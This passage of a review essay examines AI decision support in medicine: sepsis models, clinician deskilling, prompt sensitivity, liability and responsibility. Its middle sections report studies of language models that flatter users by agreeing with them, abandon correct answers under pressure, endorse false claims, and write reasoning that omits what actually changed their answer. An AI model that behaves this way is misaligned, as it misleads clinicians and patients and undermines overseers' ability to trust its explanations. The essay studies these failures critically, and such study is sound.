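This can make the record misleading. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 10:05, the score crosses the threshold at 10:40, she starts antibiotics at 10:50, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 11:30. Someone who looks only at the last three times will conclude that the software warned her and she responded. The doctor may believe this too, and think an independent source has confirmed her suspicion. The language model in the trial *From Tool to Teammate* may have misled clinicians similarly by repeating their own diagnoses to them.

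Measuring how early a warning comes from the moment the patient meets the criteria also makes a model look better than it is. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the standard Sepsis-3 definition. A warning that comes five hours before the patient meets that definition may therefore come after clinicians have already decided to treat.

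### The second version of the Epic model

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second version of a proprietary sepsis prediction model was released in November 2022. This version combines the results of many small decision trees, and each health system trains it on data from its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

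They tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90. The model evidently doesn't depend on those orders, but it may pick up subtler signs of clinicians' concern, since it still uses medication, procedures and nursing assessments.

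False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A doctor who moved from one to the other would have to relearn what the scores mean, even though the product has the same name.

Wong and colleagues also describe how use can make a model look better than it is. Their definition of sepsis required a culture, antibiotics and signs of organ failure. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason. The patient may then count as a case of sepsis, and the alert as correct. If the doctor had ignored the alert, it would have counted as a false alarm.

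The researchers found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. But the rate could also have stayed the same if the alerts prevented some cases and caused others to be recorded. The comparison between the two versions has a related weakness, because the old version ran silently and only the new one sent alerts that could influence which patients received the treatment that defined a case.

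### Do clinicians lose skill?

A clinician who relies on software may gradually become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence concerns software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). From then on, whether a doctor had its help depended on the date of the examination.

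The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

Doctors may search less actively when they expect the software to draw a box around anything important. An earlier experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues found that doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when they watched colonoscopy videos with such software. This habit could persist when the software is off.

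But the Polish study was observational, and other things changed as well. The centres performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with the software, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. This is also puzzling, because such software raised detection in the pooled randomised trials. Loss of skill could explain part of the drop, but so could a change in workload or patients that lowered detection with or without the software. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose much skill, though it may be long enough to change her habits.

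The study gives good reason to look for loss of skill elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that the software caused the decline. Hanhart and Zohar (2026) go further, suggesting that algorithmic diagnosis progressively removes the conditions in which clinicians develop independent competence. Their argument is conceptual, without new measurements. It is most plausible for trainees, who may never acquire skills their seniors already have. But software could also teach trainees by pointing out lesions they would have missed, so its effect on their skill may depend on whether they make their own judgement first.

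### Losing the baseline

Any lasting change in a clinician's skill also changes the decision she would make without the software, and therefore changes any estimate of the software's influence.

The Polish figures illustrate the difficulty. The software seems to have raised detection by 2.9 percentage points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, which is an estimate of what it adds for doctors who already work with it. But detection with the software was still 3.1 points lower than in unaided examinations before the centres introduced it. That difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed over that period.

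Software can look more valuable as doctors lose skill. Suppose doctors using the software detect adenomas in 36% of patients year after year, while their unaided rate falls from 28% to 22%. The software's apparent benefit grows from 8 percentage points to 14 because the doctors have become more dependent on it, although no additional patients have benefited.

In many hospitals the software is always on, so there are no current unaided decisions to compare with aided ones. Old records show how the same doctors decided before they changed, and a doctor who trained with the software may never have worked without it. A hospital could hide the software's output in a random sample of cases, but this would measure only how its doctors manage without the software now, after any effect it has already had on them.

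## What changes when the clinician converses with a language model?

A hospital can run a sepsis model on last year's records to find out what score it would have shown for each patient. The hospital can't do this with a chatbot, because the chatbot's answers also depend on what the clinician types. She chooses which facts to mention and how to phrase the question, and each answer affects what she asks next.

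If *q* stands for a question, a short conversation looks like this:

*q*₁ = *h*(*x*, *z*, *c*)

*a*₁ = *f*(*q*₁)

*q*₂ = *h*(*x*, *z*, *c*, *q*₁, *a*₁)

*a*₂ = *f*(*q*₁, *a*₁, *q*₂)

In a conversation, *h* is the clinician's way of turning what she knows into a question. When the software produced a score, it used only the recorded data *x*, and her private knowledge *z* and working conditions *c* mattered only when she made the decision. With a language model, *h*, *z* and *c* also affect the output. For example, a tired clinician may type ten words where a rested one would type fifty.

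Even repeating the conversation word for word might not reproduce the answers, since chatbots usually generate text partly at random. In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who had pasted in the same case could get different suggested diagnoses from the model.

### One patient, two questions

In an invented example, a 61-year-old man has had severe pain in his left side since the morning. He smokes, has high blood pressure and once had a kidney stone. One doctor types, "Man of 61, previous kidney stone, left flank pain since this morning. What should I give him for the pain?" The model recommends an anti-inflammatory drug and a routine scan for stones. Another doctor types, "Smoker of 61 with high blood pressure and sudden severe flank pain. What must I not miss?" The model puts a leaking aneurysm of the aorta, the body's main artery, at the top of its list of possible causes and recommends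 an immediate scan.

Everything both doctors typed was true, but the first had already decided the diagnosis was a stone when she wrote her question. She will probably ask about the dose next, while the second asks how to arrange the scan. Someone who later read the first transcript would find a sensible answer to every question, but could not tell from it whether the doctor had forgotten that the man smokes, never knew it, or thought it irrelevant.

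Several studies have found that wording affects real models. In an example from *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), researchers rewrote a patient's message in a more uncertain tone, which led a model to recommend extra medical resources that most physicians thought unnecessary for either version. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, made ten variants of each of 100 cases by changing details, such as past illnesses, that specialists agreed should not alter the advice. Every model they tested did worse on the variants.

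There may be no single safe way for a clinician to phrase a question to a language model. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three chatbots on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, each framed in four ways. The effects differed between the chatbots, and no framing consistently brought the advice closer to the experts' consensus. Doctors also naturally add facts as they think of them, which can spread a decision over several turns. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade Diagnostic Reasoning* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and found that this can make their reasoning worse.

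*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that short case descriptions produced more variable recommendations than long ones, but that physicians varied more than the models did.

A saved conversation also reveals more about the doctor's thinking than a saved score does, because it includes her questions. One of them, "What must I not miss?", shows that she was worried. An investigator looking into the discharge of the man with chest pain had no such evidence.

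### How doctors used the models in trials

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues did not test why doctors using GPT-4 scored so far below the model alone. Later trials have varied how doctors and models work together.

*From Tool to Teammate* tested 70 doctors with a customised version of GPT-4, using the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial. The doctors were supposed to paste in the entire case, so they had little chance to leave out a fact. One group could consult the model from the start. The other group wrote their own answers first, pasted them in with the case, and received a comparison of their answers with the model's. The first group scored 85%. The second group scored 75% before seeing the model's answers and 82% afterwards. The model alone scored close to 90%.

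These results suggest that the way of working matters, but they don't prove it. The second group had a chance to reconsider, which may have helped even without the model. More of the doctors had also used generative AI before; 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. It is also unclear how much the conversation contributed. In the second group, 14 of the 43 doctors sent nothing beyond the text they had to paste in, and all 14 still changed an answer.

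Wu and colleagues later extended their study with a trial of a much newer model. In April 2026, 101 American generalists wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor did two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked, including AI. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than the plans the leading models wrote alone.

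Only 72 of the 101 doctors sent the chatbot any messages, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case. Those who sent more messages did not score higher. Sending more messages may still help, since doctors may send more when they find a case difficult.

The transcripts help to locate the problem that the 2024 trial left open. GPT-5.4 often gave doctors suitable recommendations that they then left out of their plans. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's answers. So at least part of the loss came after the model had answered. Some omissions may have been harmless, however, because the scoring program was strict about actions that a plan implied but didn't state.

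Doctors can also benefit from a model without asking it anything. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, then saw diagnoses that a model had already produced. Their scores rose, and the differences between junior doctors and specialists were no longer significant. The study had no comparison group that tried the cases again without seeing the model's diagnoses, but it suggests that good output can help doctors who might not have known what to ask.

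The task probably matters too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the doctors using GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. It warns against concluding that models help more with treatment than with diagnosis, because the two GPT-4 trials also differed in their scoring and in the information they gave.

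These trials all used written cases. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues reported on a language model in 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. It read the record in the background and alerted the clinician when it found a possible mistake, so the clinician did not have to ask. The study covered 39,849 visits. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study.

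### When the model repeats the doctor's opinion

A doctor who tells the model what she thinks may get her own opinion back. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the model often repeated the doctor's diagnoses, and complete overlap between its recommended next steps and hers rose from 24% to 52% when it had received her answers. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering her answers, but this could not make its analysis independent of them, because they were already in the text from which it produced its reply.

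Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five models to find out when this happens. They took 500 medical questions with known answers and wrote a plausible false claim for each. In some trials the user made the claim in the first message. In others the user made it only after the model had answered correctly. Sometimes the user also cited invented evidence. The models endorsed the false claim at these rates:

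| Support for the false claim | Claim in the first message | Claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Models gave up a correct answer more often than they accepted a false claim at the start of the conversation. Invented evidence had opposite effects in these two situations. Models were also more likely to give way when the user claimed to be a physician. After answering correctly, they gave way 9.0% of the time to claimed physicians and 5.1% of the time to lay people. Putting the correct answer in the model's instructions made this less common but did not eliminate it.

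The rate varied widely between models, from 0.4% to 14.1% after a correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate and also judged all the answers. This could have favoured it, although its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters. An earlier study using the same kind of questions found that models gave way more often when the false claim came first, so the order effect may depend on the models or the method.

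Newer and larger models also give sycophantic responses. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and classed 7.1% of responses as sycophantic. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, put increasing pressure on ten models and found them easier to sway on clear questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressed 20 models for care that guidelines did not recommend, and the rate at which models gave in ranged from 0% to 100%.

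Giving more weight to a physician's opinion can be reasonable, since physicians are right about medicine more often than lay people. But a doctor needs a second opinion most when she is wrong, and a sycophantic model's agreement is less informative. In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, the doctor and the software judged independently and agreed in 74 cases, of which they were right in 72, or 97%. Suppose she now states her diagnosis first, and the model adopts it in half of the 26 cases where they would have disagreed. They then agree in 87 cases and are right in 76, or 87%. The number of wrong diagnoses that seem to have independent support rises from 2 to 11.

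If a clinician states her opinion before the model answers, the transcript will show that she did, but not what the model would have answered if she hadn't. If the hospital still has the same version of the model, someone could delete her opinion and run the case again, ideally several times because the model's answers vary randomly. This is easier than finding out what a clinician would have decided without the model.

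### Summaries and notes that software writes

Language models also affect decisions before anyone asks them for advice. A doctor may read a generated summary instead of the full record, or sign a note that software drafted from a recording of the consultation. If the summary leaves out the 61-year-old man's smoking, neither she nor any program that works from the summary will take it into account.

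Even one word added to a summary can matter. In 2024, Katherine Goodman and colleagues described a language model's summary of a chest X-ray report. The report mentioned chills and a cough, but the model added "fever", which makes pneumonia seem more likely.

Researchers measure invented content by splitting the generated text into separate statements and checking each against the source, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains. To measure omissions, they have to start from the source and look for what is missing from the generated text. In 2025, Elham Asgari and colleagues measured both in 450 notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts.

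| | Invention | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences affected | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors that could affect care | 84 | 286 |

Even small percentages of inventions and omissions can affect many notes, because a note has about 29 sentences. On average, there was one serious invention for every five notes and roughly two serious omissions for every three notes. These figures combine results from several sets of instructions to the model, and better instructions considerably reduced the number of serious errors.

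Physicians make such mistakes too. In a 2025 study, Christopher Williams and colleagues compared summaries of 100 hospital stays written by a language model with those written by physicians. The model's summaries averaged 2.9 errors and the physicians' averaged 1.8, although reviewers rated their overall quality as similar.

A doctor can check an invented statement against the record, but nothing prompts her to look for something the summary omits. *The Daily Dose* (2026) reports on a system that emails radiation oncologists a summary of each day's patients. Of the 55 staff who answered a survey after a month, 84% used it at least several times a week. They found it especially helpful when covering for colleagues, though some mentioned occasional inaccuracies. A doctor covering for a colleague is also the least likely to notice an omission, because she doesn't know the patient. The survey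 did not measure how often the summaries were wrong.

Draft notes raise the same problem as the bone age tool's draft reports. If software writes "no chest pain on exertion" and the doctor signs the note, a reader can't tell whether she read it. A saved recording can show what the patient said, but not how the doctor interpreted it.

### Does written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

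Unlike software that outputs only a score, a language model can produce a page of reasons for its answer. Many newer models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The stated reasons may be medically sound and still not describe what produced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer by changing something in the question. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. These rates may not apply to current medical use, because both models are now old and the questions were not clinical cases. But the experiment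 shows that a model can produce a detailed rationale that omits what changed its answer.

In medical experiments, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) found that when a user made a wrong suggestion with authority, the models' reasoning often justified it (*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*). Suppose a senior doctor suggests pneumonia, and the model writes that the cough and raised white cell count support this. A colleague who reads only these reasons may think the model based the diagnosis on the findings. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings without mentioning position made a similar mistake.

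Signs of careful thought can also mislead. Ping and colleagues found that models reconsidered their earlier answer in writing more often when the user challenged it, and that doing so was strongly associated with accepting the user's false claim. A doctor who reads "let me re-examine my first answer" might take it as a reason for confidence.

Written reasoning is sometimes informative, however. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) distinguishes problems so complex that a model has to work through them in writing from simpler ones, where it explains its answer by default but doesn't need to. The steps are more likely to show how the model reached its answer when the problem is complex. The distinction is plausible, but a doctor can't easily tell which kind of problem she has given the model, and even with a complex one, part of the process may remain unwritten.

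The clinician can still check the claims in a language model's rationale against the patient, as with other explanations. But if she wants to know whether her own suggestion influenced the model, it also matters whether those claims produced the answer. The same is true for an investigator who wants to know why the model was wrong.

### When several programs pass work to one another

Some newer systems divide a task between several software agents, programs that can carry out steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. One agent might summarise the record, a second propose a diagnosis, a third compare it with guidelines and a fourth draft the orders. In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "compound opacity" for the difficulty of understanding a decision that emerges from exchanges between agents. They argue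 that it can arise even when people can partly understand each agent.

In the example of the man with flank pain, the first agent might leave out his smoking. The second then proposes a kidney stone, the third confirms that the plan fits the guidelines for kidney stones, and the fourth orders a routine scan. The doctor sees a result that several programs appear to support, but the later agents were never told that he smokes, which should have changed the result. An investigator who tested only the diagnostic agent would find that its proposal was reasonable given the information it received.

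Adding agents can also reduce errors. Wu and colleagues had models review or combine one another's advice on the study's written cases. This worked best when a strong model did the final review. Reviewing a different model's advice improved scores by 2.6 points more than self-review did. Some combinations did worse than the best model alone. The experiment scored the advice but did not test whether anyone could trace an error through the chain.

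Xie and colleagues suggest that even developers may be unable to reconstruct the path to a harmful decision. Whether they can depends partly on how they build the system. If agents exchange ordinary text and the hospital keeps every message, an investigator could find the step where the mention of smoking disappeared, which she could not do inside a neural network. But she might have to read hundreds of messages for one patient, and the agents' stated reasons might not be the real ones. If the hospital keeps only the final recommendation, she can't find the step.

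There is little evidence that compound opacity causes harm in clinics. Xie and colleagues base their review on 21 articles, eight of which are also reviews, and the case for compound opacity rests largely on argument about how such systems work. The studies in Nairobi and in radiation oncology observed language models in daily use, but neither examined whether staff could trace a decision through several agents. Researchers have seen a similar loss of information between people. At Duke, for example, a nurse told the emergency doctor the risk category but couldn't explain the basis for it. It is reasonable to expect the same between programs, but nobody yet knows how often it happens or how often it changes a patient's treatment.

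## Can a decision be reconstructed afterwards, and who is answerable for it?

If a patient is harmed after a joint decision, the hospital has to work out what happened from what people and programs recorded at the time. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) describes an invented but realistic case in the British health service. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell, tired and slightly confused. Her pulse, blood pressure and other measurements are borderline. A triage program trained on old patient records rates her as low risk for sepsis, so staff delay her review by a senior doctor and see patients with higher scores first. Several hours later she develops septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

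She turns out to be taking beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. The program gave heavy weight to a fast pulse as a sign of sepsis, and the drugs had kept hers down. The investigators can't find out why the program gave her confusion so little weight, and the vendor refuses to disclose how it works.

Ibrahim and Hudson treat this case as an example of "structural opacity", which comes from the design of the system, as distinct from ordinary medical uncertainty, which further inquiry might resolve. But part of the obstacle is commercial secrecy, and the hospital could have insisted on access in its contract. It could also learn something without the vendor's help by rerunning the same version of the program with a pulse of, say, 120 instead of 85. If the rating changed to high risk, the beta blockers would largely explain the program's mistake.

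That would still not explain why the woman waited. Her measurements did not reach the conventional thresholds for calling a senior doctor either. A nurse without the program might have left her in the same queue, in which case the program's output was wrong but did not affect her wait. However, NEWS2, the early warning score that English hospitals use, gives three points for new confusion, and a patient who scores three on any single item should have an urgent review. The investigator would need to know whether the nurse noticed the confusion, whether she entered it, and whether she would have acted on it without a reassuring label on the screen.

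### What the records contain

An investigator would need at least six pieces of information, and most hospitals have only some of them.

| What she needs | Why it matters here | What the hospital usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | An update may have changed the weight of the pulse | Installation dates, often in the vendor's files |
| Input | The program can't have discounted confusion that nobody entered | The current chart, perhaps with later corrections |
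| Output as displayed | A bare "low risk" reassures more than a score with a warning | Often the score, rarely the screen |
| Time seen, and by whom | A label that came after the nurse's decision can't have influenced it | A log of which account opened which page |
| First judgement | It would show whether the nurse was worried | Usually nothing |
| Reason for acting | It might show whether she relied on the label | A short note, if any |

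Hospitals keep audit logs largely to find out who has viewed or changed a patient's data. The logs reliably record which account opened which page, and when. They can't show whether the person at the computer read the page or was the person who had logged in.

Suppose the log shows that a triage nurse saved a woman's observations at 14:02, the label "low risk" appeared at 14:03, and the nurse put the woman in the ordinary queue at 14:05. The entries would be the same whether the nurse had been about to call a doctor when she saw the label or had already chosen the queue at 14:01, while she was still taking the woman's temperature.

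Asking the nurse would help, but she now knows that the woman nearly died, so she may remember being more worried than she was, or remember the label as more decisive than it was. The woman's record also lacks the other patients' scores, which the investigator would need because staff deferred her review in favour of patients who scored higher. If the department was nearly empty that afternoon, the rating might have made no difference.

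### What safety reports reveal

Reports from many hospitals might show whether harm comes more often from the software or from the way people use it. In the United States, manufacturers, hospitals and patients report problems with medical devices to an FDA database called MAUDE. Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia analysed its reports about devices that use machine learning and found that 93% of the events involved a problem with the device and 7% a problem with its use. Two thirds of the events could have caused harm but did not, and 16% caused harm.

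Use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to cause harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). If this ratio applies to the events with actual harm, about 13% of device problems and 55% of use problems would have hurt someone. Device problems would still account for about three quarters of the harmful events, because they were much more common.

In 82% of the events, the problem was in the data that reached the device, so "device problem" does not necessarily mean a bad algorithm. The beta blockers in the sepsis case are a related example, since the program's calculation may have been sound for a patient who did not take them.

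Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* gives an example of a use problem. Some people having heart attacks delayed seeking help after their home heart monitors showed a normal rhythm. The monitors could not detect heart attacks and were not meant to, so an engineer who tested one afterwards would find that it worked.

The percentages make these categories look more reliable than they are. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) notes that MAUDE reports often leave it unclear whether the AI had anything to do with the event. One blood glucose monitor had 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions, but many of the descriptions attributed the problem to the user, including one in which the user had inserted an expired cartridge of test strips. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical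 Devices* sorts MAUDE reports into 27 categories of problem, one of which covers software. An investigator could put the sepsis case under software, use or both, and none of these labels would record what the nurse thought before she saw the rating.

Reports of adverse events are also rare. Of roughly 690 AI devices that the FDA had cleared, only 36 had any. Those 36 had 489 reports in all, including 30 injuries and one death. Somebody has to suspect the device before reporting a problem, so the low numbers are not reassuring. A doctor who followed a wrong output because it seemed reasonable will probably record a missed diagnosis and report nothing to the FDA. Errors from automation bias are therefore especially likely to be missing from the reports.

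### Should the clinician remain responsible?

The usual view is that whoever makes the decision is answerable for it, whether or not they used software. Ibrahim and Hudson cite guidance to this effect from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found 13 that took this position.

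Holding the clinician answerable makes sense because she can examine the patient and overrule the software, and the patient can talk to her. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), patients consistently wanted a human decision-maker they could identify. The physicians agreed that they were accountable, though they did not fully control how the systems worked.

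Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, asked 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital to think aloud about invented decision support programs. The physicians were willing to delegate many tasks, but many of them insisted on keeping "final responsibility". The researchers found three kinds of reason for this:

- **Psychological:** some simply wanted to stay in control. One physician did not want a computer to block him, because "I always want to do what I want".
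- **Epistemological:** some wanted to know what was going on, and would follow a suggestion more readily if the program gave them enough information.
- **Professional autonomy:** some thought that the final choice belonged to the physician, whatever the software could do.

Better explanations would satisfy only the physicians with the second kind of reason. All three kinds concern who has the last word, and none concerns answering to a patient afterwards. A physician can want the final say without wanting all the blame, and the phrase "final responsibility" makes it easy to confuse the two. The physicians had little experience of decision support in their records, so they might answer differently after using a real program for a few years.

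In British interviews for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), most participants held clinicians ultimately responsible, but one doctor who signs treatment orders wondered how much of the blame for wrong advice should fall on the developers. AI experts in *Bridging perspectives* (2026) suggested that responsibility stays with the clinician if the developer has clearly explained what the system is for, but may otherwise return to the developer. This seems fair, though the developer of the triage program could meet that condition by printing "not validated in patients on beta blockers" on page 40 of a manual, where clinicians might not see it.

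### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, argue that the usual arrangement is unfair to clinicians. Just as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine, a clinician can absorb liability for a system that she did not design and can't inspect. In their example, a program recommends insulin for diabetes. The doctor may not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation makes her doubt her own judgement. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, a court may still hold her negligent.

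English law gives patients reason to sue the clinician rather than the software's developer. To win a product liability claim against the developer, a patient has to prove that the software was defective, which may require expensive experts and access to the software. The relevant law dates from 1987, and software supplied without hardware may not count as a product under it. Courts also assess a product as it was when supplied, which fits badly with software that later receives updates. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. The clinician's employer usually has to pay, under a rule called vicarious liability, but the patient must first prove that the clinician was at fault.

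In principle the clinician can then ask the developer to contribute, but she faces the same difficulty of proving that the developer is liable. The developer's contract may also rule out such claims.

Someone might reply that the patient receives compensation and the hospital pays, so it hardly matters whom the court blames. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) answers that a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even if it costs her nothing. The developer, meanwhile, has less reason to fix a fault that somebody else pays for. A regulator can also stop a dangerous doctor from practising, whereas software engineers have no comparable system of professional regulation. (Regulators do examine many of their products.)

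The argument that clinicians are liability sinks is convincing about how the law distributes risk, but it does not show that courts have often held doctors liable for following software, and there are few relevant cases. Lawton and colleagues would prefer programs that predict the results of each treatment and leave the recommendation to the doctor and patient. This would give the doctor a more familiar role, but a wrong prediction might influence her just as much as a wrong recommendation.

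A new EU directive on product liability covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, will be able to presume a defect that is excessively difficult to prove. A vendor that refused to explain its program, as in the sepsis case, would then be taking a legal risk, but the directive does not settle how much the program influenced the nurse.

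### Does responsibility make clinicians check?

Holding clinicians responsible might at least make them more careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 96 Chinese physicians, randomly assigned to four groups that received different statements about who was responsible. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their answers.

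| What the physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and developer are equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. Accuracy was lower with equal responsibility, though not statistically significantly, and significantly higher with reminders. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups changed their answers more often than those in the other two groups, so the benefit of the reminders can't come just from accepting more advice.

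With 24 physicians in each group, the confidence interval for the effect of full responsibility runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10, so a useful effect is still possible. A statement on a screen is also a weak substitute for the possibility of a lawsuit. A reminder that depends on the physician and the AI disagreeing can't help when both make the same mistake.

Fear of liability can encourage clinicians to follow the software. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (2022), clinicians worried about being sued for not responding to a high score, or not responding fast enough. Of the 20 professionals in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), three worried about the legal consequences of not following a recommendation. Two others thought AI could protect them by documenting the reasons for a treatment. It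 might, but if a doctor copies the software's reasons into her notes for legal protection, it is harder to find out later what her own reasons were.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", in which they cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On a common view, a person is responsible for a result only if she could have known about it and had some control over it. A doctor can't know how the machine reached its diagnosis. Its developers can't fully predict its behaviour, because the machine can change its own rules while it is in use. The machine itself can't feel guilt or accept punishment.

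One of his examples is a program for detecting lung cancer that misses few tumours but produces more false alarms, so some healthy people go through worry, expense and unnecessary treatment. The example is somewhat less troubling than it seems, because someone chose to accept more false alarms and can be asked to defend that choice. Many diagnostic programs also keep the same rules between updates, but their developers still did not choose each rule the programs learned.

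Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, replies that we must know what a doctor's responsibility is before we can tell whether AI removes it. He uses the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility. An action is *attributable* to someone if it reflects her character or values, so that she may deserve blame. She is *answerable* for it if she owes others an account of why she did it. She is *accountable* for it if others may demand an explanation or impose a penalty because she broke a norm that defines their relationship, such as the relationship between doctor and patient.

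A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame, even when no software is involved. Giubilini discusses a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but he owes the family an apology and an explanation because drivers have a duty not to hit people. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener says that someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it owes neither, because there is no duty to guard against breaking vases.

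The nurse in the sepsis case resembles the lorry driver. She may not deserve blame for trusting a program that her hospital told her to use, but she had a duty of care, so she still owes the patient an account of what she did. On this view, cases where nobody is to blame for a harm are not new in medicine.

This seems right, but the nurse may owe an explanation and be unable to give an accurate one, because she does not know how much the label influenced her. German trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) firmly rejected handing responsibility to AI, yet some acknowledged that its advice could subtly change their own sense of responsibility. Strong and colleagues found 24 studies that proposed explainability as a way to make joint work safer and more accountable, but only 6 that proposed measures such as documenting when and how AI had influenced a decision.

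### What can a patient ask to be told?

English hospitals have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell the patient the known facts after a serious safety incident and to apologise. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that opaque software undermines this duty. In their view, a meaningful explanation should give the main clinical features behind the output, its logic in medical terms, and how reliable the system is for similar patients.

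But the legal duty requires the hospital to disclose only facts it knows. It could comply by telling the woman that the program rated her as low risk and that nobody has been able to find out why. Ibrahim and Hudson are really arguing for a broader professional duty to justify decisions. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) note in *Critical Engagement* that philosophers dispute whether accountability and consent require transparent software at all. Ibrahim and Hudson's three requirements also concern only the program, so a hospital could meet all of them and still not tell the woman whether the nurse had been about to call a doctor.

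A patient might also want to know about the software before treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must discuss the risks that matter to a patient when she decides about treatment. Although the case was not about AI, it might support a patient's claim to be told about a program's known weaknesses, but it does not clearly create a right to know that a doctor used the program.

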